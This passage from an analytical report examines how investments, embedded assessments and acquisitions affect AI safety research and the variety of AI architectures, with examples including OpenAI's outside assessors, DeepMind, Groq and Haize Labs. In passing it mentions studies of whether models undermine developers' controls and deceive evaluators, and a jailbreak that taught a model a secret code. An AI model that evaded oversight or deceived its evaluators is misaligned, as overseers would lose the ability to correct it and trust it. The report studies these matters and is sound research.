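The types of deal Goodfire considered give the larger company different amounts of control. The entries below describe the usual arrangement for each type, which a contract can change.

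| | Minority investment | Embedding | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topics | The start-up, perhaps with advice from investors | Both, within the access that the host grants | The buyer |
| Who decides what to publish | The start-up | The outside researchers, after the host has checked for confidential information | The buyer |
| Access to the larger company's unreleased models | None by default | Some, for a limited time | As much as the buyer allows its own staff |
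| Work for competing laboratories | Continues | Can continue | Continues only if the buyer agrees |

If an interpretability company with 50 researchers placed five of them in a laboratory, the laboratory would directly control at most 10% of the company's research effort. If it bought the company, it would control the work of all 50. Without a purchase, the laboratory could still influence the other 45 by becoming a large customer, because the company might then develop tools to suit it or hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass it.

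A purchase could still produce better research. Answering some questions about how training changes a model requires saved copies from many stages of training, along with the data and code, and laboratories rarely give all of this to outsiders. If Goodfire had joined OpenAI, it might have learned more about the most advanced models while publishing less and helping fewer developers. Anyone judging the deal by counting papers would see the drop in publishing but miss much of what Goodfire had learned.

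Under the OpenAI agreement, staff of a company that Anthropic invested in will examine the models of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. OpenAI's rules for outside assessors cover conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods. These rules can protect OpenAI's secrets, but they cannot remove an assessor's financial interest in keeping OpenAI as a customer.

### Terms for the other assessors

OpenAI had some influence over the topics before the outside assessors arrived. In September 2026, it published four areas it wanted them to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes the finding. Many security researchers accept similar delays, which can protect users, but a long delay would make a finding less useful to other laboratories.

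Apollo Research and Transluce have published some of their terms. These may differ from Goodfire's, but they show how a host can affect the results without choosing the conclusions.

| Assessor | Subject | Time at OpenAI | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
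| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | The same right to request removals, and no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no payment, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the work.

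Because of the ban on publishing results about internal models, if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception twice as often in an internal model as in released ones, it could publish only the figure for the released models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full results. OpenAI might then fix the problem, but researchers elsewhere would not learn how serious it had been.

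Apollo Research has a similar right to explain its limits, which Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the access was very narrow. She said only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships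 over time.

On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the project. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. If so, Apollo would still be studying the topic it chose but would have too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

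### Testing companies with new owners

Haize Labs is an example of how a sale can redirect safety work even when the buyer has no competing product. Leonard Tang founded the company in 2024. It did red teaming for leading AI laboratories, attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and sold large companies a platform for testing and monitoring their AI systems. In October 2024 its researchers published a way to get around a language model's safeguards by teaching the model a secret code.

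Beacon Software, a Canadian company that buys software businesses, announced in September 2026 that it had acquired Haize Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that the team will become Beacon's applied AI research group. Beacon owns 45 software companies with more than 22,000 customers, from campgrounds to construction firms. Tang will lead development of an AI system for use across Beacon's companies. He expects the largest corporations to have plenty of AI, and thinks it is harder to make AI useful to the smaller businesses where most people work.

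The buyer wants the team's skills, but for different customers, so neither a killer acquisition nor neglect explains this change. Red teaming for a laboratory can reveal a weakness in a model before millions of people use it, while testing a campground's booking assistant mostly protects that business and its guests. Both are safety work, so a count of the people doing it might show no change. Beacon's first priority for the group is AI infrastructure that its companies can share, which suggests that some of the team will move from testing systems to building them.

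The sale may have sped up an existing shift, since Haize Labs was already selling to ordinary companies and laboratories were doing more of their own testing. Less than three months after the sale, it is too early to judge its effect on publication.

Other purchases of testing firms had varied results.

- In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, whose software helped companies test and monitor applications of language models. Humanloop closed its platform the following month.
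- In September 2025 the security company Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, known for a public game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. About six weeks later Lakera released an open test of AI agents' security with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute.
- In March 2026 OpenAI announced the purchase of Promptfoo, which makes a tool for finding weaknesses in AI applications. OpenAI planned to build the technology into its platform for business agents and to keep the open-source version available.

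Work on the Lakera test almost certainly began before the deal, so its release shows that the buyer allowed publication but not that the buyer funded new public research. Promptfoo's open-source code is also limited evidence of what its staff now study, because they could maintain the public tool while spending most of their time on problems specific to OpenAI's products.

All three firms worked mainly on the security and reliability of applications, a kind of safety work that customers pay for. What happened to them is weak evidence about research without an obvious market, such as studies of whether a future model might hide its goals.

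### DeepMind under Google

Among AI laboratories with a strong interest in safety, DeepMind has been owned by a large company the longest. Its founders set conditions when they sold it to Google in 2014. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, has said that one condition barred military use of its technology. Google also agreed to create an ethics board, but never made its members public.

In its early years under Google, DeepMind expanded its safety research. Its researchers published work on how to interrupt an AI system without teaching it to resist, and joined OpenAI in a 2017 study that trained systems from human preferences. Google's money made a larger laboratory possible, and in 2019 alone Google waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. But almost nobody published safety research in 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, and interest then grew in several places at once, so DeepMind might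 have done more of it under another owner too.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more independence under a separate legal structure, partly because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, which left the final decision about DeepMind's research with its owner. This does not show that Google had used that power to change a safety project.

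In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under Hassabis. The new Google DeepMind had the more commercial task of building the Gemini models to compete with ChatGPT. Both laboratories already belonged to Google, so the merger is a test of reorganisation rather than a change in ownership. It also came five months after ChatGPT appeared, when Google had reason to move researchers to language models even without a merger.

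The ban on military use was hard to preserve. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. A condition that founders negotiate at a sale can weaken years later, even if the company isn't sold again and the same founder is still in charge.

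The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and a review process that required several people's approval. Some said the company had blocked papers that could help competitors or make Gemini look bad. Their accounts do not show how many safety papers the rules affected.

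Publication rules can distort measures of research direction. Suppose a laboratory writes 80 capabilities papers and 20 safety papers a year. If it starts withholding half of its capabilities papers, outsiders will see 40 capabilities papers and 20 safety papers. Safety's share of the published work rises from 20% to 33%, although no researcher has changed topic. If the laboratory instead withheld safety papers that reflected badly on its products, the share would fall, again with no change in the research being done.

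Safety and interpretability research has continued at Google DeepMind. In August 2024, its team for the safety of very advanced AI reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Safety's share of research effort could still have fallen, since the company was also expanding its work on Gemini.

The interpretability team has kept publishing too, and its direction has changed for a reason unrelated to ownership. In July 2024 it released a large collection of sparse autoencoders for outside researchers. In March 2025 it reported that simpler methods detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. By December 2025 it was arguing that researchers should judge interpretability methods by how well they help with specific safety problems, instead of trying to understand a whole model.

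Google's interpretability team moved away from sparse autoencoders because it had tested the method and found the results disappointing. If Google had bought an interpretability start-up in early 2025, an observer might have blamed the purchase instead. The team published the disappointing results within days of the *Financial Times* report, which suggests that the publication rules did not stop every unfavourable result.

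DeepMind has continued to do safety research under Google's ownership. It is harder to know whether an independent DeepMind would have put a larger share of its effort into safety, or whether it could have afforded to train the models its safety researchers now study.

### Companies and universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared safety research at five companies and six universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington.

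Strauss and colleagues separated research on models before release from research on problems that arise in use. They found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, mainly alignment and testing, while attention to problems in use, such as bias, declined. They also found large gaps in research on AI deployed in health care and finance, and on misinformation, copyright and addictive features. They recommend giving outside researchers more access to data on how people use AI.

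This is good evidence that companies publish a different mix of safety research from universities, but it does not measure the effect of deals. Companies and universities would differ in access, resources and incentives even if no laboratory had ever bought or funded another. Companies can study their own models before release, while most academics first see them afterwards. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities find it increasingly hard to examine advanced models because private laboratories hold the data, computing power and engineering talent. Companies also have legal and commercial reasons not to disclose harm to their customers.

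The trend over time has a similar problem. Suppose one company publishes 10 papers on alignment and 10 on bias each year, and then a new company starts publishing 20 a year on alignment. Alignment's share of corporate papers rises from 50% to 75%, though neither company has changed direction. Something like this could have affected the real figures, because Anthropic was founded in 2021, after the study period began, and has concentrated on alignment.

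Grouping all companies together also hides the difference between a laboratory that Google owns outright and laboratories that have partnerships with their investors. To measure the effect of a deal, a study would have to follow the same laboratory before and after the deal and include a comparison group.

These data also do not cover the newest arrangements. The count by Delaney and colleagues ends in July 2024, and the one by Strauss and colleagues ends in March 2025, a month before Anthropic invested in Goodfire.

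Embedding independent researchers in AI companies could spread the companies' emphasis on pre-release research to independent groups. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Transluce also investigates incidents involving deployed AI and studies risks to children. It intends to continue its public research, but each researcher it places at OpenAI has less time for that work. If the larger assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 goes ahead, the number of people Transluce still has working on deployed AI will indicate how much of its effort has shifted to pre-release research.

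## Alternative architectures and the variety of AI research

A deal can strengthen the dominance of transformers run on graphics processors (GPUs) if the buyer drops an unusual design, or weaken it if a large company pays for a design that a start-up could not afford to finish.

### Why variety has value

Suppose 100 researchers can work on two designs, and nobody knows whether either will reach some goal. With all 100 researchers, the leading design has a 60% chance. With 80, its chance is 57%, and the other 20 researchers give the second design a 15% chance. If the two designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.43 × 0.85, or about 63%. (These numbers are invented.)

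Splitting the researchers helps here because the last 20 add little to the leading design. If moving them cut that design's chance of success to 50%, the chance that at least one design works would be 57.5%, and keeping everyone on the leading design would be better. The benefit also disappears if both designs would fail for the same reason.

A laboratory acting alone has little reason to fund an alternative design, because competitors could adopt it too if it worked. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes this as a social dilemma. It adds that variety helps users whom the main design serves badly, such as schools and hospitals with little data. Variety also gives researchers more ideas to combine. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, combined neural networks with an older method of searching through possible moves.

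### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but the approach won wide acceptance only in the 2010s. Deep networks need huge numbers of multiplications, which general-purpose processors did slowly. GPUs, originally designed for graphics, could do many at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

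Companies now design chips for neural networks, which can put other ideas at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are built to multiply large tables of numbers. She accepts that nobody can easily tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so the capsule network may have had other weaknesses.

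A poor fit with existing chips can outweigh a new design's advantage. Suppose a design needs half as many calculations as a transformer, but existing chips do them at a fifth of the speed. Each experiment then costs 2.5 times as much, even though it would cost half as much on a chip made for the design. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. Chip makers also need a use that will last more than three years, so they mostly design for models that already sell. The chip commitments in cloud partnerships add to this pressure.

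*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it in steps instead of writing one word at a time. Chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect such models even if they would be better in the long run.

Researchers can also adapt their work to the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for upcoming chips before they are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a market. Others fit an unusual design to standard chips. Albert Gu and Tri Dao wrote the main algorithm of Mamba, a state-space model they released in December 2023, around the way GPUs use memory. Designs that can't be adapted in this way remain at a disadvantage.

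### Measuring variety

Klinger and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure whether AI research has narrowed. They collected 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before formal publication. From these, they took about 89,000 papers in four categories covering AI and machine learning, then added papers from other categories that used the same technical terms unusually often.

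To find topics, they linked words that appeared in the same abstracts and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into clusters. This produced 750 topics, of which they dropped 193 that were too generic or too hard to interpret. They then measured diversity in three ways.

- Balance depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics. One version is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, which is higher when research is more concentrated.
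- Weitzman diversity depends on how different the topics are from one another, whatever their size.
- The Rao-Stirling index combines the two. For every pair of topics, it multiplies their shares by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

In an invented example with two research portfolios, the distance between transformers for text and transformers for images is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit logical rules, is 0.9 from both.

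| | Transformers for text | Transformers for images | Symbolic reasoning | Herfindahl | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.121 |
| Portfolio B | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.226 |

For portfolio A, the Rao-Stirling index is (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.121. Portfolio B scores almost twice as high because its two largest topics have little in common. The Herfindahl index does not capture this difference, and neither does Weitzman diversity, which would not change even if symbolic reasoning shrank to 1% of the research.

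### A plateau from 2017

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity levelled off earlier in most versions. The plateau mostly remained when Klinger and colleagues changed how they selected AI papers, used another method to find topics, or drew the same number of papers from each year, though diversity fell slightly in some of these tests. The word "narrowing" in the paper's title is therefore stronger than most of the results support.

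The researchers then compared random samples of 1,000 papers that had at least one company author with random samples of 1,000 that had none. Company papers were less diverse on every measure. Part of this gap could be because company papers come from fewer organisations. Even if each company covered as many topics as each university, a few companies together might cover fewer topics than hundreds of universities.

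A comparison of 188 individual organisations between 2018 and 2020 gave weaker results. Companies' research appeared narrower in 15 of 18 statistical models, but the estimate was more than twice its standard error in only five. Half the models also include a separate baseline for each organisation, which makes the estimate for companies hard to interpret because an organisation rarely switches between being a company and a university. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the organisations with the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft.

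The difference in subjects is clearer. Companies published relatively more on language, images, recommendation systems and large-scale computing, and less on symbolic methods, evolutionary algorithms, health, and ethics and law. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) similarly found that universities explored a wider variety of topics, including the theoretical foundations of AI. Klinger and colleagues found that companies did specialise in one safety-related topic, adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model.

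### Evidence since 2022

Klinger and colleagues' data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release. More recent measurements cover the years since, but none uses the same method.

| Study | Papers | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | AI papers on arXiv | To August 2020 | Diversity rises after 2012, then stagnates from 2017 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 494,311 AI papers in journals and conferences | 1990–2021 | Topics become more equal in size until about 2012, then less equal |
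| Bekkerman and colleagues | Computer science papers on arXiv | 2015–2025 | Papers become steadily more alike |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | 80,814 papers at five AI conferences | 2017–2025 | Language models grow from under 4% of papers to 19% |

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) describes its result as consistent with a narrowing of AI research, but the two studies disagree about the years from 2012 to 2017. A likely reason is that more groups of researchers began posting on arXiv in those years, which would add topics to the site even if the field were not becoming more varied. Sampling the same number of papers from each year does not remove this effect.

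*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers. Computer science papers became more alike from 2015 to 2025. The average distance between them fell at an almost steady rate, slightly more slowly from 2021, and ChatGPT's release did not noticeably speed up the fall. The researchers attribute the fall to the growth of deep learning and generative AI.

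This does not prove that AI research itself became narrower. If AI's share of computer science rises from 40% to 70%, the chance that two random papers are both about AI rises from 16% to 49%, so the average pair becomes more alike even if AI papers are as varied as before. Measures based on text can also mislead in other ways. Bekkerman and colleagues found that an apparent loss of variety in biomedical research came largely from standard wording about licences and authors' contributions.

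In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted fewer than 340 conference papers with "language model" among their keywords in each year up to 2022, and 3,720 in 2025. From 2022 to 2025, the number of all other papers nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to 16,100. Language models took a much larger share of the research without reducing the total amount of other work, although a small line of work could still have disappeared.

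None of these measures counts architectures directly. The variety of designs can shrink while the variety of topics grows, because papers on different topics, such as medical scans and legal documents, may use the same transformer. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that researchers now apply one basic design to text, images and sound, and warns that a shared architecture can create shared blind spots.

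*Citations Are Late* (2026) counts model designs in papers on language processing. Between 2016 and 2022, recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry a memory forward, fell from 43% to 7%, while transformers rose from 0% to 47%.

### How company research influences other researchers

Companies could narrow the range of AI research without publishing most of the papers if other researchers follow their lead. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received 26 citations on average, about twice as many as other papers. The ratio stayed close to two after they adjusted for topic and publication year.

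Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, tried to measure how ideas spread. They calculated what share of the papers citing work that contains a given term also use the term. For example, if 100 papers cite Big Tech research on fairness and 30 of them mention fairness, the share is 30%. Across all terms, they found no significant difference between Big Tech and universities. When they compared only terms used by both groups, those terms were more likely to spread from Big Tech papers. The most-cited papers had authors from both Big Tech and universities. The researchers conclude that the claim that Big Tech dominates AI research is oversimplified, though their data end in 2020.

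In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. The main comparisons cover 2018 to 2022.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Average age of the work cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 years |
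| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 5.03 years |

The study's main finding is that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. Those percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means 570 papers each have at least 570 citations. The h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours the smallest group. The medians are better evidence of the same pattern.

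The other two results are modest. Industry-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than average, but papers in each of the other groups showed an even stronger preference for citing their own group. The preference for recent work is a difference of about three months.

University researchers may also change how they work when they collaborate with companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) found that teams with both university and company researchers are closer to companies in how they choose questions and share code, and that their papers and code are more successful. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) found that university teams' papers were more novel but less cited, and that mixed teams resembled industry teams. Working with companies may cause this similarity, or companies may choose partners who already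 work in a similar way.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a deal, because none follows a laboratory before and after one. Klinger and colleagues separated DeepMind's papers from Google's, but DeepMind had published little before Google bought it. Giziński and colleagues note that standard databases leave out publications by laboratories such as Anthropic, which are central to many recent partnerships.

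### Intel, Nervana and Habana

In 2016 Intel bought Nervana, a start-up designing chips specifically for neural networks. In December 2019 it paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, which made chips for the same purpose. Within two months Intel had stopped developing Nervana's training chip, and it kept Nervana's chip for running trained models only to meet existing customer commitments.

This is the closest AI parallel to a drug company that buys an overlapping project and ends one of the two. Unlike in a killer acquisition, Intel ended its older project and kept the one it had just bought. Intel also had no large profit from AI training chips to protect. Nvidia dominated that market, and Intel was looking for a way to compete. The decision is easier to explain as a choice of the better of two similar designs than as a result of the replacement effect.

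Intel also stopped relying mainly on Habana's design. Habana's third-generation chip, Gaudi 3, arrived in 2024, but Intel missed its target of $500 million in Gaudi sales that year. Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive, blamed slow adoption partly on software that was hard to use. In January 2025 Intel decided not to sell the planned successor, and in October it announced a new GPU for data centres, despite having bought two companies that designed alternatives to GPUs. The software problem fits Hooker's argument, since programmers already had mature tools for Nvidia's chips.

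Naveen Rao, one of Nervana's founders, is trying again outside Intel with Unconventional AI, a start-up that raised $475 million in December 2025 to develop a much more energy-efficient kind of computer for AI.

### Meta, Scale AI and world models

Meta's investment in the data-labelling company Scale AI in June 2025 affected a line of research that had little to do with data labelling. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division included FAIR, the basic research laboratory Yann LeCun founded in 2013. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, some of them at FAIR, but spared the new team building its most advanced models.

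LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta to found a company, now called AMI Labs, that develops world models. These learn to predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. LeCun argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because predicting text teaches them too little about the physical world. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, so the research has continued outside Meta.

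Meta's investment in Scale brought in the executive who led the reorganisation, but the deal may not have been its main cause. Meta's Llama 4 language models had disappointed many users in April 2025, which gave the company a reason to focus on catching up. Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, announced that month that she was leaving. LeCun had argued publicly for world models since at least 2022, so his disagreement with the emphasis on language models began before the deal.

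World models also depart only partly from the standard design. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in the same month as its investment in Scale, uses transformers to learn from video by predicting abstract representations of missing parts. It differs mainly in what it learns to predict, and it runs well on existing chips. That may make such work easier to continue at a start-up than the development of an unusual chip.

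Khanbayov and Kurban list world models among the topics that might grow rapidly between 2026 and 2028. But their method is a weak predictor. In an earlier test, 27% of the topics it flagged surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics.

### Nvidia and Groq

Groq designed the language processing unit (LPU), a chip for running trained models, as an alternative to the GPU. It keeps a model's parameters in fast memory on the chip and plans every operation in advance, so it can generate text very quickly. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license the technology and hire key staff, including founder Jonathan Ross. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia-Groq US$20 billion acquisition* (2026) describes the licence as non-exclusive and values the deal at about $20 billion.

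Nvidia turned Groq's technology into a product, although the start-up had looked like a candidate for a killer acquisition. Nvidia dominated the market, and Groq's chip could replace some of its sales. According to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year*, which relays a CNBC report, the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of equipment, is in full production. The cloud company Nebius plans to install it alongside Nvidia's GPUs later in 2026.

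Selling the LPU together with GPUs turns a possible substitute into a complement. This gives Nvidia a reason to keep developing the LPU, but to improve it for tasks that GPUs do badly rather than for those where it could replace them. An independent Groq would have had no reason to limit the LPU in this way, though it might have struggled to pay for new chips.

Groq has become less of an alternative. Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, reports that Groq now plans to deploy Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, which are based on Groq's own technology. The engineers allege that the deal gave Nvidia both the LPU and the team that built it, and that the board kept billions of dollars from other shareholders. Their complaint is about money, but if the engineers are right about the team, the non-exclusive licence may do little to keep independent development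 of the LPU going. The LPU survived the deal, but Nvidia now controls most of its future, as well as that of the design it was meant to challenge.

The US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia and Groq structured their licensing deal to avoid an antitrust investigation, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in ServerNews' *Минюст США проверит сделку NVIDIA с Groq, но это ничего не изменит* (2026).

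### Convergence on what works

Researchers may have converged on transformers because transformers work better. If so, the decline in recurrent networks reflects progress, and continuing to devote 43% of language papers to them would have wasted effort. Klinger and colleagues accept that some variety may reflect inertia, or a lack of the skills and equipment to adopt better methods.

A dominant AI design can also lose its position. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that convolutional networks, once the standard design for images, reached a plateau and declined after 2021 as transformers spread. Google researchers developed the transformer and published it for everyone to use, even though the company's products already used recurrent networks, which the transformer went on to replace.

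Large companies still fund alternatives to the standard transformer. Nvidia and IBM have released language models that combine transformer layers with Mamba's state-space layers, and Google showed an experimental text diffusion model in May 2025. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that research is moving from making models larger towards safety, AI agents, and models that combine text with images or sound. However, much of that variety comes from new uses of the transformer.

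The alternative architectures that companies fund most readily run on chips they already own. The hardware lottery would predict this, but a sensible company would also make this choice if those designs were the most promising. Separating the two explanations would require comparing each design on a chip made for it, and nobody has paid for such a chip for most unusual designs.

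## How to detect a change of direction in research output

Each mechanism should produce a different pattern in research output. If a buyer ends competing projects, the acquired team's output should fall sharply in the topics it shared with the buyer and change little in its other topics. If researchers join the buyer's projects, their topics should gradually move towards the buyer's. A pattern that only one mechanism should produce is called a signature. Most signatures also have a false alarm, which is an unrelated event that produces a similar pattern.

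| Mechanism | Signature | Where to look | Most likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending overlapping work | A sharp fall in the target's overlapping topics and none in its other topics | Papers and code, sorted by topic | The team continues the work but stops publishing it |
| Moving researchers | Authors' topics drift towards the buyer's after they move | Papers linked to career records | Authors adopt the buyer's vocabulary but not its topics |
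| Planning for a sale | A start-up's topics drift towards a likely buyer's before any deal | Papers, patents and product descriptions from the start-up's early years | Start-up and buyer both follow a popular field |
| Contract terms | A sudden break when partners sign or amend a contract | Model releases, and code written for particular chips | A new chip or model arrives at about the same time |
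| Changed returns | A shift across the whole field, including companies outside the deal | Conference papers and job advertisements from many companies | A breakthrough changes everyone's plans |

An acquired team's research moves away from the buyer's when the team drops topics the two shared, and closer when its researchers join the buyer's projects. Both can happen at once, as when chip designers abandon their own chip to work on the buyer's. A classification with a single topic for AI chips would show no change in that case, so the topics have to be narrow enough to separate rival designs.

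### Sorting papers and measuring distance

Researchers can sort papers into topics by hand, by keyword or with a language model. They should fix the list of topics before looking at what happened after the deal, and hide each paper's date and author affiliations from the person or program doing the sorting.

Random mistakes in sorting papers make an effect look smaller. Suppose the sorting puts 10% of overlapping papers in the "other" group and 10% of other papers in the "overlapping" group. A true fall of 17 percentage points would appear as a fall of 13.6. Mistakes that begin with the deal are more dangerous because they can look like a change in research. If a new owner prefers to call safety testing "quality assurance", anyone relying on a keyword search will wrongly conclude that safety research has stopped.

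A common measure of how close a team is to its buyer compares the shares of their work in each topic:

similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is topic i's share of the team's papers and bᵢ is its share of the buyer's. The result is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have no topic in common. Suppose a start-up's papers are 70% on interpretability, 20% on language models and 10% on robotics, while the buyer's are 10%, 80% and 10%. Their similarity is 0.40. If the start-up's mix changes to 40%, 50% and 10%, the similarity rises to 0.85. The buyer's shares should be fixed at their values before the deal, because otherwise the similarity could also rise if the buyer moved towards the start-up.

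Bena, Erel and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship-Specific Investments and Firms’ Boundaries*, used the wording of patents to measure distance. For each merging company, they found similar companies outside the deal and listed the words that only the merging company used. They calculated the share of words in an inventor's patents that came from the merger partner's list. This method excludes vocabulary that the whole field shares, so a fashionable term would not make every inventor seem to drift towards the buyer.

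The study covers US mergers between 1976 and 2014 and is among the best evidence that acquisitions change the direction of research as well as its amount. It focuses on inventors who stayed and whose earlier patents drew on much the same prior work as the partner company's. After a completed deal, these inventors at the acquired company used about 30% more of the buyer's distinctive vocabulary, relative to the average. This estimate accounts for changes among their less closely related colleagues and among inventors at companies whose deals fell through. The increase began in the second year and grew over the next three. Less closely related inventors at acquired companies showed no such increase.

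The change did not require the two companies to combine their teams. About 92% of the later patents by the acquired company's inventors included nobody from the buyer. But the result provides little evidence about people who left, and only 28% of acquired inventors patented again with the merged company within five years.

Wording can also change for reasons unrelated to research. An acquired company may start using the buyer's patent lawyers, who have their own habits of phrasing. Bena and colleagues tested this and concluded that it was unlikely to explain their result. AI papers may similarly adopt the buyer's standard descriptions of its chips, software and safety policies, so a study should delete these before comparing texts.

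### Code, jobs, staff and models

Papers appear months after the work, and many companies write few of them, so public code reveals a change sooner. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) studied the programming language Rust after its main corporate sponsor, Mozilla, laid off staff, comparing actual activity with a projection of earlier trends. Twenty weeks after the layoffs, the numbers of new projects and new developers were both more than 20% below the projection. The study also grouped developers by how closely they had worked with Mozilla's staff, a method that could show whether an AI deal affects outside collaborators. A fall in public code may not mean that work has slowed, though, since a buyer can move development to a private repository.

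Job advertisements give an earlier view of a company's plans. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research accounted for 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. OpenAI was advertising 21 jobs connected with designing its own chips, and Anthropic had none. The research group Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of both companies' advertisements, described in *Leading AI companies*, so a study could check whether the advertised roles changed at the date of a contract.

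A topic's share of all open roles is a poor measure of research direction because sales hiring has grown so quickly. At Anthropic, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of openings in a year. If a company keeps advertising 24 research jobs while its total openings double from 100 to 200, research falls from 24% to 12% of openings even though its research plans haven't changed. Each topic's share of research jobs is a better measure, though one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson point out.

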